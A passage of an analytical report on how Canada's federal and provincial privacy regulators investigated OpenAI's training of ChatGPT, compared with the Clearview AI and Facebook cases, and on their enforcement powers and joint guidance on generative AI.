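Quebec's law normally requires an organization to collect information from the person concerned, unless that person agrees to its collection from someone else. Consent must be "clear, free and informed" and given for specific purposes. The Commission was more open than the two western provinces to the idea that people who post online know how others may use their information. It considered that a reasonable, well-informed person understands that others might use what they publish for legitimate purposes, and it accepted that a website's terms could properly inform people about AI training.

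The forum's terms and privacy policy would therefore matter in Quebec, as would whether the woman had written the post herself and whether she was under 14, in which case a parent or guardian would generally have to consent. OpenAI argued that it could assume people had given permission for anything third parties published about them. The Commission replied that OpenAI should not collect information when in doubt. It left the issue unresolved because OpenAI could not show that it had checked its sources. A company could in principle comply by making those checks.

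### Why no single law is the strictest

The decisions about users' own conversations with ChatGPT don't fit the ranking that the previous example might suggest, with the federal law as the most lenient and the western provinces' laws as the strictest. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on these conversations, because one notice at sign-up was not enough. Quebec's Commission changed its preliminary view after OpenAI described a further notice, and accepted that people with accounts or the mobile app had received enough information. It found a breach only for people using the free web version without an account, who saw the notice only after sending their first message.

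Quebec was stricter about the settings. ChatGPT used people's conversations for training unless they switched this off. The Commission found that this broke section 9.1 of Quebec's law, the rule on protective default settings that TikTok also broke, and that OpenAI had been in breach since the rule took effect in September 2023.

OpenAI argued that the rule concerns who can see information, not how a company uses it internally. The Commission disagreed, partly because a model can reveal something from its training to other users. It recommended that OpenAI train on a user's conversations only if the user opts in, but OpenAI did not promise to do this.

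The default matters because few people change it. OpenAI said a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. Until April 2024, anyone who opted out through the account settings also lost their chat history, which the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices called a deceptive design. Changing the default would probably have affected what OpenAI collects more than any notice would.

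### How much of the split came from the law

The commissioners attributed their different conclusions to differences between their statutes. The British Columbia and Alberta offices added that, because their Acts are more specific, they did not have "the latitude" to interpret them as broadly as the federal commissioner interpreted the federal Act. This explanation is convincing for the forum post, because whether someone gave information to OpenAI is a question of fact, which a pragmatic interpretation of the law cannot change.

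It is less convincing as an account of the federal result. PIPEDA's looser standard allowed, but did not require, the commissioner to find the matter resolved. He acknowledged that future training data would probably still include some information about private individuals that was posted years ago, or by other people without their knowledge. The offices had already found that someone who posted before ChatGPT existed could not have expected this use, and greater public awareness since then does not change that for a 2015 post. The federal conclusion therefore depends mainly on the filter and on the commissioner's judgment that the remaining information is a small enough part of the whole.

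The offices also differed about freedom of expression, which Canada's constitution protects. The federal commissioner weighed it when accepting OpenAI's new approach. Quebec's Commission held that whether OpenAI had properly informed people was a question of fact that required no balancing.

The western provinces' commissioners clearly found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 unlawful, but only strongly hinted that OpenAI's current models are too. They wrote that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for scraped data, which seems to cover any model trained on the web. Elsewhere in the report, however, they declined to draw a conclusion about models they had not examined.

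### What OpenAI promised

The offices first asked for much more than they got. Their preliminary recommendations asked OpenAI, among other things, to stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, such as social media and forums, and to train future models only on personal information for which it had valid consent. They also asked it to remove from its existing models information collected without consent, or show why it could not, and to give sources for personal information in ChatGPT's answers.

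OpenAI replied that it already complied with the four laws in most respects. It described the filter, a web search feature that links to sources, and a new retention policy, and after further discussions it agreed to additional measures. The offices acknowledged that these differed in many respects from what they had recommended. The report came out on May 6, 2026, so the deadlines fell in early August and early November:

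- **On publication:** a blog post for Canadians, in English and French, explaining how OpenAI uses their data and advising them not to share sensitive information with ChatGPT.
- **Within three months:** a fuller public explanation of the sources of training data, and a notice about training that people without an account see before their first message.
- **Within six months:** data exports that are easier to read, with an explanation of how to challenge them; a report confirming that OpenAI does not use retired datasets to develop models; and a test of a safeguard that makes ChatGPT refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives.
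- **Every quarter:** a report to the offices, with evidence, until OpenAI has met all its commitments.

OpenAI published the blog post, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*, in which a company spokesperson described the process with the commissioners as collaborative. OpenAI also seems to have provided the explanation of sources, since *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* now tells readers that the company may train on public forums, blogs and posts, including their own. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the other deadlines. It sends quarterly reports to the offices, which do not appear to have published any assessment of them by early December 2026.

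OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The federal commissioner treated the withdrawals as part of the solution, reasoning that they ended OpenAI's overbroad use of personal information. But the offices found that the company had kept the earlier datasets and was still using them for training. OpenAI's current safeguards should mask much of what those datasets contain, but it has not promised to stop using them.

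### Too lenient, or impossible to follow?

Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, defended the federal result by saying the measures would significantly limit the personal information in new models, and promised to keep monitoring OpenAI. One argument that he was too lenient is that OpenAI's filter could still miss a lot of personal information. OpenAI reported that the filter caught 98% to 99% of the personal information in a standard test, after the company had adjusted it using a small part of that test. At that rate, it would miss 10 to 20 million identifiers in a training set that contained a billion, and it may do worse on ordinary web pages.

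Outsiders can now check some of this because OpenAI has released a version of Privacy Filter that developers can run on their own computers, though it may differ from the one OpenAI uses in training. We would learn more about the federal outcome from an independent test on real web text than from another quarterly report.

The federal settlement also gave OpenAI little reason to regret its approach. The company trained on Canadians' information without valid consent, built a business on the result, and resolved the federal case mainly with measures it had adopted during the investigation. White's *Probe finds ChatGPT's model training violated Canada's federal, provincial privacy laws* reports that the regulators made recommendations instead of imposing penalties because the company had cooperated. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, was blunter than her federal counterpart, calling it "very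 troubling" that OpenAI did not appear to have given privacy compliance adequate thought (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report*, 2026).

The opposite objection is that the western provinces' rule is impossible to follow. OpenAI told the offices that it cannot identify and notify the people mentioned in raw web text, and that the privacy laws may not suit technology whose developers have no direct relationship with those people. Any developer that trains on scraped web pages would have the same difficulty, and the two commissioners' reasoning would apply to it too, so a strict reading would make most chatbots unlawful in both provinces. Yet neither commissioner ordered OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT when they published the report. The rule is hard to defend as a practical standard if no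 developer can meet it and the regulators do not enforce it.

The offices answered that the laws apply to every technology and that only legislatures can change them. McLeod called for new privacy laws that would let companies develop AI while protecting people's information, and British Columbia's commissioner, Michael Harvey, wrote to a minister urging reform. This is a reasonable division of labour, but until the legislatures act, companies face two standards for the same training run. MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT* warns businesses that complying with the federal law does not mean complying with provincial ones, and that even under the federal law they cannot rely on changing public attitudes alone to justify implied consent.

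## Is the shared jurisdiction sound in law, and can the authorities make a company obey?

OpenAI agreed to change some of its practices, but it disputed the four authorities' right to investigate it. One of its arguments concerned only British Columbia. If that argument were correct, the province's stricter consent rule would not apply to ChatGPT, and other companies with customers across Canada could make it too.

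### The clause that seems to forbid overlap

OpenAI argued that British Columbia's commissioner had nothing left to investigate because the federal commissioner was already investigating the company under PIPEDA. It relied on section 3(2)(c) of the province's Act, which makes the provincial law give way where the federal one applies.

But Ottawa's exemption order does the reverse, so each law, read literally, gives way to the other. British Columbia's commissioner avoided this circularity by applying the federal order first. Once the order has removed PIPEDA from activity within the province, section 3(2)(c) has nothing to exclude there. On this view, both offices can investigate the same company because each examines a different part of its activity.

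The British Columbia office also appealed to cooperative federalism. In the joint report published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, it argued that the two Acts' history and interlocking structure show that legislators meant them to work together. Removing the province's authority whenever the federal office exercised its own, it said, would defeat that purpose.

This reasoning works well for a message that someone types in Vancouver. It is harder to apply to a web crawler, which may copy a page both inside the province and across the border at once. If both laws cover that copying, section 3(2)(c), read literally, removes the provincial one. Cooperative federalism is a weaker answer here than it looks, because the province itself wrote that its law should give way. The commissioner's reading is still better, because OpenAI's would make the provincial Act nearly useless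 against online companies, which almost always move data across borders.

The offices added that the province's appeal court had recently confirmed the commissioner's jurisdiction in a joint investigation, evidently referring to *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). That appeal was about whether the province could regulate a foreign company, and the parties did not argue over section 3(2)(c), so OpenAI or another company could still raise that section in court.

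### Reaching a company with no office in the country

OpenAI's other main argument was that Canadian law could not reach anything it did before it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, because it had no staff or establishment in Canada until then. Accepting this would have removed much of the case, because OpenAI scraped the data for GPT-3.5 and trained the model before the release. The offices replied that building the product on information about people in Canada was "inextricably connected" to selling it. They also pointed to the company's continued use of the datasets.

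Both sides accepted that the answer depends on whether there was a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the constitutional version of this test for provincial laws in 2003 and reaffirmed it in 2023. Judges look at the relationship among the province, the subject of the law and the company, then ask whether applying the law would respect other jurisdictions and be fair to the company.

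The connection does not have to be the strongest one available, so several regulators can pass the test at once. The 2023 case concerned an alleged stock fraud that crossed provincial borders. The judges agreed with Ontario's securities regulator that having several authorities pursue the same scheme is "a feature, not a flaw" of securities regulation.

### Clearview AI and the scraping of faces

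Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition, mainly to police. Its software copies pictures of faces from public websites such as Instagram and YouTube, converts each face into a numerical identifier and stores it indefinitely. A client uploads a photograph and receives matching pictures with links to their sources. The database held about three billion faces in 2017 and 30 billion images by 2023.

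The four Canadian offices began investigating early in 2020, and Clearview left the Canadian market that July. In their joint report of February 2021, the offices recommended that the company stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting images of the faces of people in Canada and delete those it had. Clearview confirmed that it had stopped offering the service, but called the other two recommendations unjustified and impossible to follow.

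In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner issued a binding order that prohibited Clearview from offering its service in the province. The order also required the company to make "best efforts" to stop collecting facial images of people there without their consent and to delete those it held. Alberta and Quebec made similar orders. Clearview had already agreed, in litigation in Illinois, to take steps to stop collecting facial images of that state's residents and to block searches for them. It told British Columbia's commissioner that it could not do the same for his province, but did not explain why.

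Clearview challenged all three orders. The Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court, rejected its challenge in December 2024. According to Torys (2025), a law firm, the judge held that people's information remains subject to the privacy law of the place where they live even when it is available online. The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the result on February 18, 2026.

The appeal judges did not object to the joint work. British Columbia's commissioner had adopted the whole joint report as part of his decision, so they looked for his reasoning in both the report and the decision. A joint report can therefore supply the legal reasons for a binding provincial order. But if its passage on one province's law is weak, a court could overturn that province's order, whichever office drafted the passage.

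On jurisdiction, Clearview argued that its link to British Columbia after July 2020 was merely incidental, because it had no clients there and its crawler collected images regardless of location. The judges concluded that access to the province was essential to the company, because its business depended on collecting faces everywhere and it said it could not leave British Columbia out. They noted that Clearview's position would make any company with a global crawler immune from domestic privacy law. Clearview warned that a single photograph of one British Columbian would now make the Act apply. The court answered that this case was about systematic collection for profit.

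The ruling weakens OpenAI's argument about the period before ChatGPT, because crawling alone was enough to connect Clearview to a province where it had no customers. OpenAI could reply that it never set out to identify people, and the judges stressed that Clearview was selling personal information. But they also relied on the scale of Clearview's collection and its inability to exclude the province, and OpenAI's scraping is similar in both respects.

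Clearview had also argued that pictures on public websites were "publicly available" and so exempt from the consent requirement. British Columbia's regulation gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples of exempt sources. The court accepted the commissioner's narrow reading, reasoning that authors create most of the content in such publications, while users create most of what appears on social media. It also found it reasonable to conclude that Clearview lacked an appropriate purpose.

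Clearview's argument from freedom of expression failed in British Columbia. The Court of Appeal held that judges use the constitution to interpret a provision only if its wording is ambiguous, and that the commissioner had not considered the wording ambiguous. The court therefore did not decide whether the regulation itself restricts expression too much.

### Alberta reached the question that British Columbia left open

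In May 2025, Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench of Alberta found that the province's definition of "publicly available" information breached the constitutional right to freedom of expression. Torys (2025) reports that he faulted the text of the regulation rather than the commissioner's interpretation of it. The problem extended well beyond Clearview, because ordinary search engines also copy pages without asking the people mentioned on them, and a definition limited to sources such as magazines leaves them without a clear exemption. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault reads the decision as clarifying what search engines and other organizations may collect from the internet for reasonable purposes.

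The judge removed the restrictive wording but upheld the order against Clearview, and the order remains in effect, according to the legal magazine Canadian Lawyer. Both results can stand because the commissioners had made two separate findings against the company, one about consent and one that its purpose was unreasonable. A wider exemption for public information might answer the first finding, but it does not affect the second.

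OpenAI is in a different position because the offices accepted its purpose as legitimate and Alberta left only the question of consent unresolved, which a wider exemption would affect. Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, connected the Clearview decision to OpenAI while the ChatGPT investigation was still under way, as the title *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* suggests.

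The offices cited the Alberta ruling in their overview of the ChatGPT findings and concluded that OpenAI could not have used the exemption because its sources were so varied. OpenAI had not specifically claimed the exemption. A developer that claimed it source by source would have a stronger case in Alberta than the joint findings imply.

British Columbia's regulation uses similar language, so wording that is unconstitutional in one province remains in force in the other. The way courts review commissioners' decisions makes such splits more likely. On questions of interpretation, the British Columbia judges asked only whether the commissioner's reading was reasonable, so two commissioners could read similar clauses differently and both win in court.

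None of the three challenges seems to be over:

- **British Columbia:** Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada on April 20, 2026 for permission to appeal. The docket of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed the last written argument on June 1 and no decision at that stage.
- **Alberta:** The province's Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for October 9, 2026, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), a status page that the office has since updated. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.
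- **Quebec:** In March 2025 the Court of Quebec partly granted Clearview's request to keep material confidential. When the Ontario Bar Association compared the cases in 2026, that court had not yet decided whether the order was valid.

The courts have no equivalent of a joint investigation. Clearview has argued many of the same points in three provinces, and a win in one would not cancel the orders in the others. A Supreme Court judgment could settle the shared constitutional questions.

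### What each authority can impose

The table sets out what each office can do once it has found a breach.

| Authority | Main power | Financial penalties | Who must go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal commissioner | Recommendations and negotiated commitments | None of its own; the Federal Court can award damages | The commissioner, to get a binding order |
| British Columbia | Binding orders | None of its own; courts can fine organizations for specified offences | The company, to overturn an order |
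| Alberta | Binding orders | None of its own; courts can fine organizations for specified offences | The company, to overturn an order |
| Quebec | Binding orders and penalties | Penalties of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover; court fines of up to $25 million or 4% | The company, to overturn an order or penalty |

Quebec's maximum penalties took effect in September 2023, and each is the higher of two amounts. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before then, so a large penalty for the original scraping would have been hard to justify. Penalties could matter much more for models trained since.

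Whether an office can issue orders, shown in the last column, probably affects the outcome more than the size of any fine. If it can, a company that disagrees has to sue and persuade a judge that the regulator was wrong. If the office can only recommend, the company can decline and wait for the regulator to sue.

An order still has limits against a company abroad. The Court of Appeal called British Columbia's order enforceable, but the dispute was over whether "best efforts" was too vague. The court did not explain how the province would make a company with no Canadian clients delete files on foreign servers. OpenAI has more to lose from an order to stop serving a province, because it had several hundred thousand paying subscribers in Canada in January 2024.

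### Facebook and the cost of having to sue

The Facebook case shows how long the federal route can take. It began with a 2018 complaint about "thisisyourdigitallife", an app that collected information about its users and their Facebook friends. CIPPIC (2026), a public-interest law clinic that took part in the appeal, reports that 272 Canadians installed the app, but Facebook estimates that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000. The app's developer sold data to Cambridge Analytica for political targeting.

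After Facebook rejected the joint findings of April 2019, the federal commissioner took the company to the Federal Court in 2020, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Facebook did not adequately protect user data in Cambridge Analytica scandal*. The court hears the matter afresh rather than just reviewing whether the commissioner's report was reasonable, so the commissioner had to prove the breaches to the court with evidence. In 2023 the judge could not conclude that Facebook had broken the law on either consent or safeguards.

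The commissioner won on appeal on September 9, 2024. In *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc*, the Federal Court of Appeal found that Facebook had neither obtained meaningful consent nor adequately protected the data. According to heise online's *Facebook's data transfer to Cambridge Analytica was wrong in Canada after all*, the judges considered Facebook's terms too long and vague and faulted the company for never reviewing its partners' privacy policies. Unlike the 2019 settlement in the United States, the ruling cost Facebook no money.

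Even after that victory, Facebook is still under no binding court order to follow the joint findings, which are more than seven years old. The Federal Court of Appeal suspended its own order in December 2024 while Facebook sought a further appeal. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* shows that the court agreed in June 2025 to hear the case, held the hearing on March 19, 2026 and reserved its decision. An October 26 post on the Canadian Privacy Law Blog still treated the case as undecided.

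The two offices, which had investigated Facebook jointly, also had unequal roles in court. The federal commissioner is a party to the appeal, but British Columbia's commissioner could take part only as an intervener. The Supreme Court limited each intervener to ten pages of written argument and five minutes at the hearing, and barred interveners from saying which side should win.

The Supreme Court's judgment will matter beyond Facebook. One issue is how far an organization must monitor the third parties to which it discloses data, according to an article on Mondaq, which carries law firms' commentary. Another is what counts as meaningful consent. In the Clearview case, British Columbia's appeal judges adopted the 2024 Facebook ruling's view that privacy law balances a company's need against a person's right, rather than weighing two equal rights. If the Supreme Court rejects that view, the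 British Columbia court's reasoning would lose some of its support.

British Columbia's commissioner had a binding order against Clearview ten months after the joint report, whereas the federal commissioner waited more than five years for a favourable ruling against Facebook. The cases aren't fully comparable, because the Facebook case had more complicated facts and the company had a better argument on consent. An order also doesn't guarantee obedience, and Clearview has said it cannot comply. But the order has remained in place during Clearview's appeals, while Facebook has had nothing to comply with.

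The federal office often negotiates instead of suing. In the December 2026 compliance letter, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted Meta's promise to use "reasonable efforts" to improve how it helps people recover hacked or disabled accounts. In return, the office paused its investigation and will close it once Meta has met its commitments. If Meta falls short, the commissioner must give it written notice and 30 days to fix the problem before resuming the investigation. The agreement may help users sooner than a lawsuit would, but a resumed investigation would lead only to more recommendations unless the commissioner then went to court.

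### Three attempts to strengthen the federal law

Bill C-36 is the government's third attempt to fix this weakness. Both earlier bills lapsed because Parliament's session ended before members had passed them. The 2022 bill, C-27, contained an AI statute, and it would have let the federal commissioner issue binding orders and created a tribunal to impose penalties. It lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the session early.

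Gowling WLG notes that Bill C-36 has no tribunal, so the proposed Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would presumably impose penalties itself. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives a maximum of $10 million or 3% of global revenue, while *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) gives $25 million or 5%. These are probably two tiers, with the higher one for more serious offences, as in Bill C-27. Either maximum would exceed any penalty the federal office can impose today. *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (CP24, 2026) reports that the bill would also recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data.

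The new Commission would also regulate online safety. Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* reports that experts have both praised this combination and raised concerns about it. The provinces' 2022 memorandum is with the present federal privacy office, so they would have to make new arrangements with the Commission or rely on transitional rules to carry the old ones over.

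When Parliament returned in September 2026, Rijo reported that the bill's fate depended on the autumn session. Parliament Audit does not expect the law to take effect until about 2030. Until then, a company that rejects a federal recommendation can still wait for the commissioner to sue. If the bill gives the new Commission binding powers, the company would have to act first, but it could still go to court, as Clearview has done over the provincial orders for nearly five years.

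## How do authorities with different laws issue common guidance?

In December 2023, every privacy regulator in Canada endorsed the same principles for generative AI. Four of the regulators were investigating ChatGPT at the time and later reached different conclusions about it under their own laws. Agreeing on the principles was easier than agreeing about ChatGPT, largely because the principles bind no one, including the regulators.

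### Four kinds of document

The table lists the regulators' main kinds of guidance, from most to least formal. None has the force of law, so a document's weight depends on who supports it and how they adopted it.

| Document | Who writes it | How they adopt it | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Federal, provincial and territorial commissioners together | They pass it at their annual meeting | AI in health care (2026) |
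| Joint principles | The same commissioners | Their offices agree on a text and publish it together | Generative AI (2023) |
| Joint statement | Any group of authorities, often from several countries | Each authority chooses whether to sign | Scraping of personal data from websites (2023) |
| Single-office guidance | One commissioner's office, sometimes after a public consultation | The office decides alone | AI in medical note-taking |

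Commissioners mostly address resolutions to governments, because only legislatures can change the law. They use joint principles to explain to organizations how they think existing law applies. The distinction is not strict, though, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026), by the federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators, includes the 2023 principles among the commissioners' joint resolutions.

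Joint statements let Canada's federal privacy commissioner act with foreign counterparts. The G7 privacy authorities issued one on AI in October 2024, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published it. Signing a statement gives a commissioner no new powers over companies.

Guidance from a single office is usually the most detailed. Alberta, British Columbia and Ontario have each issued their own on AI scribes, programs that turn a recording of a medical appointment into notes. Clinics in the three provinces follow different Acts, so a common text would probably have to leave out some of what a clinic needs to know. The federal office is preparing guidance on personalized algorithmic pricing, in which a seller uses personal information to set the price a person is shown. It will first hold a consultation and aims to develop the guidance in 2027, according to the Office of the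 Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026).

The least formal document may matter most to a company, because the office that wrote it may also investigate the company. In January 2026, Ontario's privacy commissioner and its human rights commission published joint AI principles. The principles add no clear legal duties, but the two bodies said they would use them to assess whether organizations' AI systems respect privacy and human rights, according to Torys' *Ontario’s IPC and OHRC issue principles for responsible AI use* (2026). The 2023 national principles include no such commitment.

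### The generative AI principles of 2023

The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, announced the principles on December 7, 2023, at a symposium his office had organized (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Canadian privacy regulators launch principles for responsible development and use*, 2023). The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* contains the full text, which has nine headings: legal authority and consent, appropriate purposes, necessity and proportionality, openness, accountability, individual access, limits on collection and use, accuracy, and safeguards.

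The commissioners divided the advice between companies that develop or provide AI systems and organizations that use them, such as employers or hospitals. The term "users" excludes private individuals but includes businesses that further train someone else's model on their own data.

Suppose a developer builds a chatbot and an insurer uses it to help decide claims. The commissioners expect the developer to:

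- publish where its training data came from and its legal authority for collecting it;
- filter personal information out of the data before training, where possible and appropriate;
- have testers try to misuse the system, and fix what they find;
- warn the insurer about known errors and risks;
- arrange independent audits.

The insurer, by contrast, should have evidence that the chatbot is necessary and likely to be effective, not just potentially useful. It should tell claimants how it uses the chatbot, keep records that explain each decision, and let them request a human review of the result. If the chatbot infers something about a claimant, such as a likely illness, the insurer should treat the inference as personal information.

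The commissioners also listed some "no-go zones", uses they expected to find unacceptable under any safeguards. These included making fake intimate images of real people, designing chatbots to coax personal details out of users, and publishing false or defamatory information about someone. They said the list would not bind them in later cases.

Most of the advice uses the word "should". The commissioners explained that privacy law already requires organizations to follow many of these points, but they did not mark which ones. A company cannot tell from the text alone whether a given sentence describes a legal duty or good practice. Following all of it would not guarantee a favourable finding, since the principles "do not bind any specific investigations or adjudications". This clause is sensible because a commissioner who promised to apply a joint text would risk putting it ahead of the statute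 that the legislature passed.

The law firm Torys predicted in *Canadian privacy regulators weigh in on how to comply with privacy laws* (2024) that the text would still influence later investigations and decisions. In Canadian Lawyer's *Privacy Commissioner offers up principles for using and developing generative AI systems*, Charles Morgan, a lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, compared it to "planting a stake in the ground". He thought the commissioners were claiming authority over generative AI while Parliament was still considering a separate AI statute.

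When the ChatGPT findings came out in May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada used its backgrounder to recommend the principles to other organizations. It did not present them as a standard that OpenAI had broken, which would have been unfair for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI had trained those models before the principles existed. The findings were based on the four statutes and, for three of the offices, on their older consent guidelines, which therefore influenced the case more directly than the principles did.

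### One sentence on accuracy, several legal duties

Under the accuracy principle, organizations should keep personal information as correct, complete and current as their use of it requires. In the ChatGPT case, the offices applied different accuracy rules, although the principle is worded like a single national rule.

If a rental company in Vancouver asks ChatGPT about an applicant and rejects them because the answer wrongly includes a criminal record, British Columbia's accuracy rule applies. The rule probably does not apply if a curious neighbour asks the same question and does nothing with the answer, because no decision follows and no other organization receives the information. The federal and Alberta laws require OpenAI to take reasonable steps towards accuracy in both conversations. Quebec's accuracy rule concerns only decisions.

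The commissioners knew that their laws differed, and they noted in a footnote on appropriate purposes that Quebec's law uses its own wording. They added no such note to the accuracy principle. They warn generally that duties vary with the type of organization and its activities, but not that they vary by province. A developer could therefore read the document carefully and not learn that the same wrong answer may be a breach in Calgary but not in Montreal.

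This vagueness has some advantages. A developer that met the broadest version of the duty everywhere would also satisfy the narrower ones and would not need to work out which province a user was in. But a company might mistake the shared wording for a statement of the law and then be surprised by one regulator's findings.

### The 2026 resolution on AI in health care

The commissioners adopted their resolution on AI in health care in Ottawa on September 15, 2026, at an annual meeting that Dufresne hosted with the federal information commissioner. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's announcement the next day, *Canada’s privacy and information regulators collaborate to advance transparency, privacy and accountability* (2026), mentioned discussions about AI but not the resolution. The regulators did not publish the resolution until October 29.

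The offices coordinated their announcements of the guidance. British Columbia's office and the Yukon Information and Privacy Commissioner (2026) issued the same release with different quotations. British Columbia quoted its own commissioner, while Yukon quoted Ontario's and listed the federal and Ontario offices as media contacts.

Ontario, which has no general private-sector privacy law, may also have had a large part in drafting the national resolution, and seems to have supplied its framework. Under the resolution's six principles, AI systems in health should be privacy-protective, valid and reliable, safe, human rights affirming, transparent, and accountable. Ontario's principles from January had the same six themes, as DLA Piper's *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI* (2026) describes them.

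The commissioners made four requests to federal, provincial and territorial governments:

- review, amend or adopt laws so that AI systems in health meet the six principles;
- consult the privacy regulator in their jurisdiction when drafting those laws;
- involve the public, especially people from marginalized groups;
- legally require everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health care to have an effective system of governance and accountability.

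The requests came while Parliament was still considering the federal privacy bill, C-36. Eleven days after the resolution, Horizon's *Health researchers warn proposed federal privacy law could expose sensitive medical data* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that gaps in the bill could leave medical information open to commercial exploitation. Neither the researchers nor the commissioners can make Parliament change the bill.

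The advice to developers is more specific than in 2023. They should know where their training data came from, keep testing their systems in real use, give clients and patients a way to challenge the results, and make the most protective privacy settings the default. Quebec already requires this last step for many products, and the Commission found that ChatGPT's settings broke the rule. Elsewhere in Canada it is generally a recommendation. Common guidance can therefore spread one province's rule to the others, but a company that ignores the rule risks a penalty only where it is law.

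The commissioners were more cautious about their own work, promising to coordinate joint enforcement, guidance and public education "to the extent possible", according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Canada’s federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds call* (2026). That qualification would matter if clinics in Toronto and Vancouver bought the same AI scribe. Ontario's commissioner would apply Ontario's health privacy law, and British Columbia's would apply its general private-sector law. The federal commissioner might also be involved if recordings crossed a border. Ontario has not signed the 2022 memorandum that the four offices use for joint investigations, so the three commissioners would need another arrangement for sharing confidential files, which the resolution does not create.

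### Regulators of different subjects in one forum

The commissioners' annual meeting brings together regulators of the same subject from different governments, while the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum brings together federal regulators of different subjects. The forum began in June 2023 with three members, and the Copyright Board joined in 2024, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum*. The chair rotates every year.

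The members include the federal privacy office, the Competition Bureau, the Copyright Board, and the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. The Competition Bureau describes itself as an independent law enforcement agency. The Copyright Board sets fees for the use of some copyrighted works and can license a work when nobody can find its owner.

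Authorities with different laws might need to talk because one use of AI can raise questions under several of those laws. For example, an AI-generated advertisement that copied a singer's face and songs to sell a fake investment could raise questions about privacy, deceptive marketing and copyright, and about broadcasting rules if a television station aired it. Matthew Boswell, then Canada's competition commissioner, said in 2024 that many concerns about AI "cut across our mandates", according to Canada Regulatory Review's *Digital regulators forums*.

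The Forum's main work on AI so far is:

- **September 2025:** a paper on synthetic media, such as AI-generated images and video. Digital Policy Alert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum released paper on synthetic media in digital landscape* (2025) lists copyright, deceptive marketing, privacy and broadcasting among its subjects.
- **May 2026:** a workshop for regulators and outside stakeholders on AI. The heads of the four members, or their deputies, were due to speak, according to Singh (2026), in *Federal regulators to examine AI impacts on competition, privacy and broadcasting*.
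- **2026:** *Canadian Regulatory Perspectives on Principles Informing the Development and Use of AI*, a paper on principles for AI in general.

Canada's Digital Regulators Forum makes recommendations but not binding policy, according to IAPP's *Staff of Canada's Digital Regulators Forum share insights from year one* (2024). Its list of publications contains papers, statements and reviews of its own work, but no joint investigation. It has no provincial members, so it cannot by itself settle differences between federal and provincial privacy laws.

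### Does guidance change what companies do?

No published study seems to have measured whether Canadian companies changed their AI practices because of the 2023 principles, and the health resolution is too recent to judge. Guidance does seem to reach companies' advisers, since Torys and DLA Piper both summarized it for clients. DLA Piper also told organizations in Ontario to review their AI governance, but it is unknown whether those organizations did so.

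OpenAI's case is a small and discouraging test of such guidance. In December 2023, the commissioners wrote that information about an AI system should be readily available before, during and after its use. When OpenAI began offering ChatGPT without an account in April 2024, it showed users the training notice only after their first message. OpenAI promised to do what the guidance recommended only as a result of the investigation.

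Two other points in the principles had little visible effect on OpenAI. The commissioners asked developers to publish the sources of their training data, but in 2026 the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices still found OpenAI's explanation too vague. The commissioners also encouraged developers to let data protection authorities audit their systems. OpenAI refused to give the four offices access to its systems, although it may have done so before the principles were issued.

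OpenAI did build a filter that masks personal information before training, as the principles recommend. But the four offices had been investigating the company since May 2023, seven months before they published the principles, so the investigation could explain the filter just as well. OpenAI is also unrepresentative of companies in general because it was already in a legal dispute with the regulators. A cooperative company with no case against it might follow the guidance without anyone recording it.

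The commissioners do not seem to expect voluntary adoption to be enough, since they asked governments to legally require accountability systems in health care. Guidance may still work better in health care than it did with OpenAI, because hospitals and clinics buy many of the products and answer to privacy commissioners themselves. These buyers could refuse to buy an AI scribe unless its developer showed where the training data came from. Comparing their contracts from before and after October 2026 would be a fairly easy way to check whether they do.

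## How do Germany's state and federal authorities coordinate?

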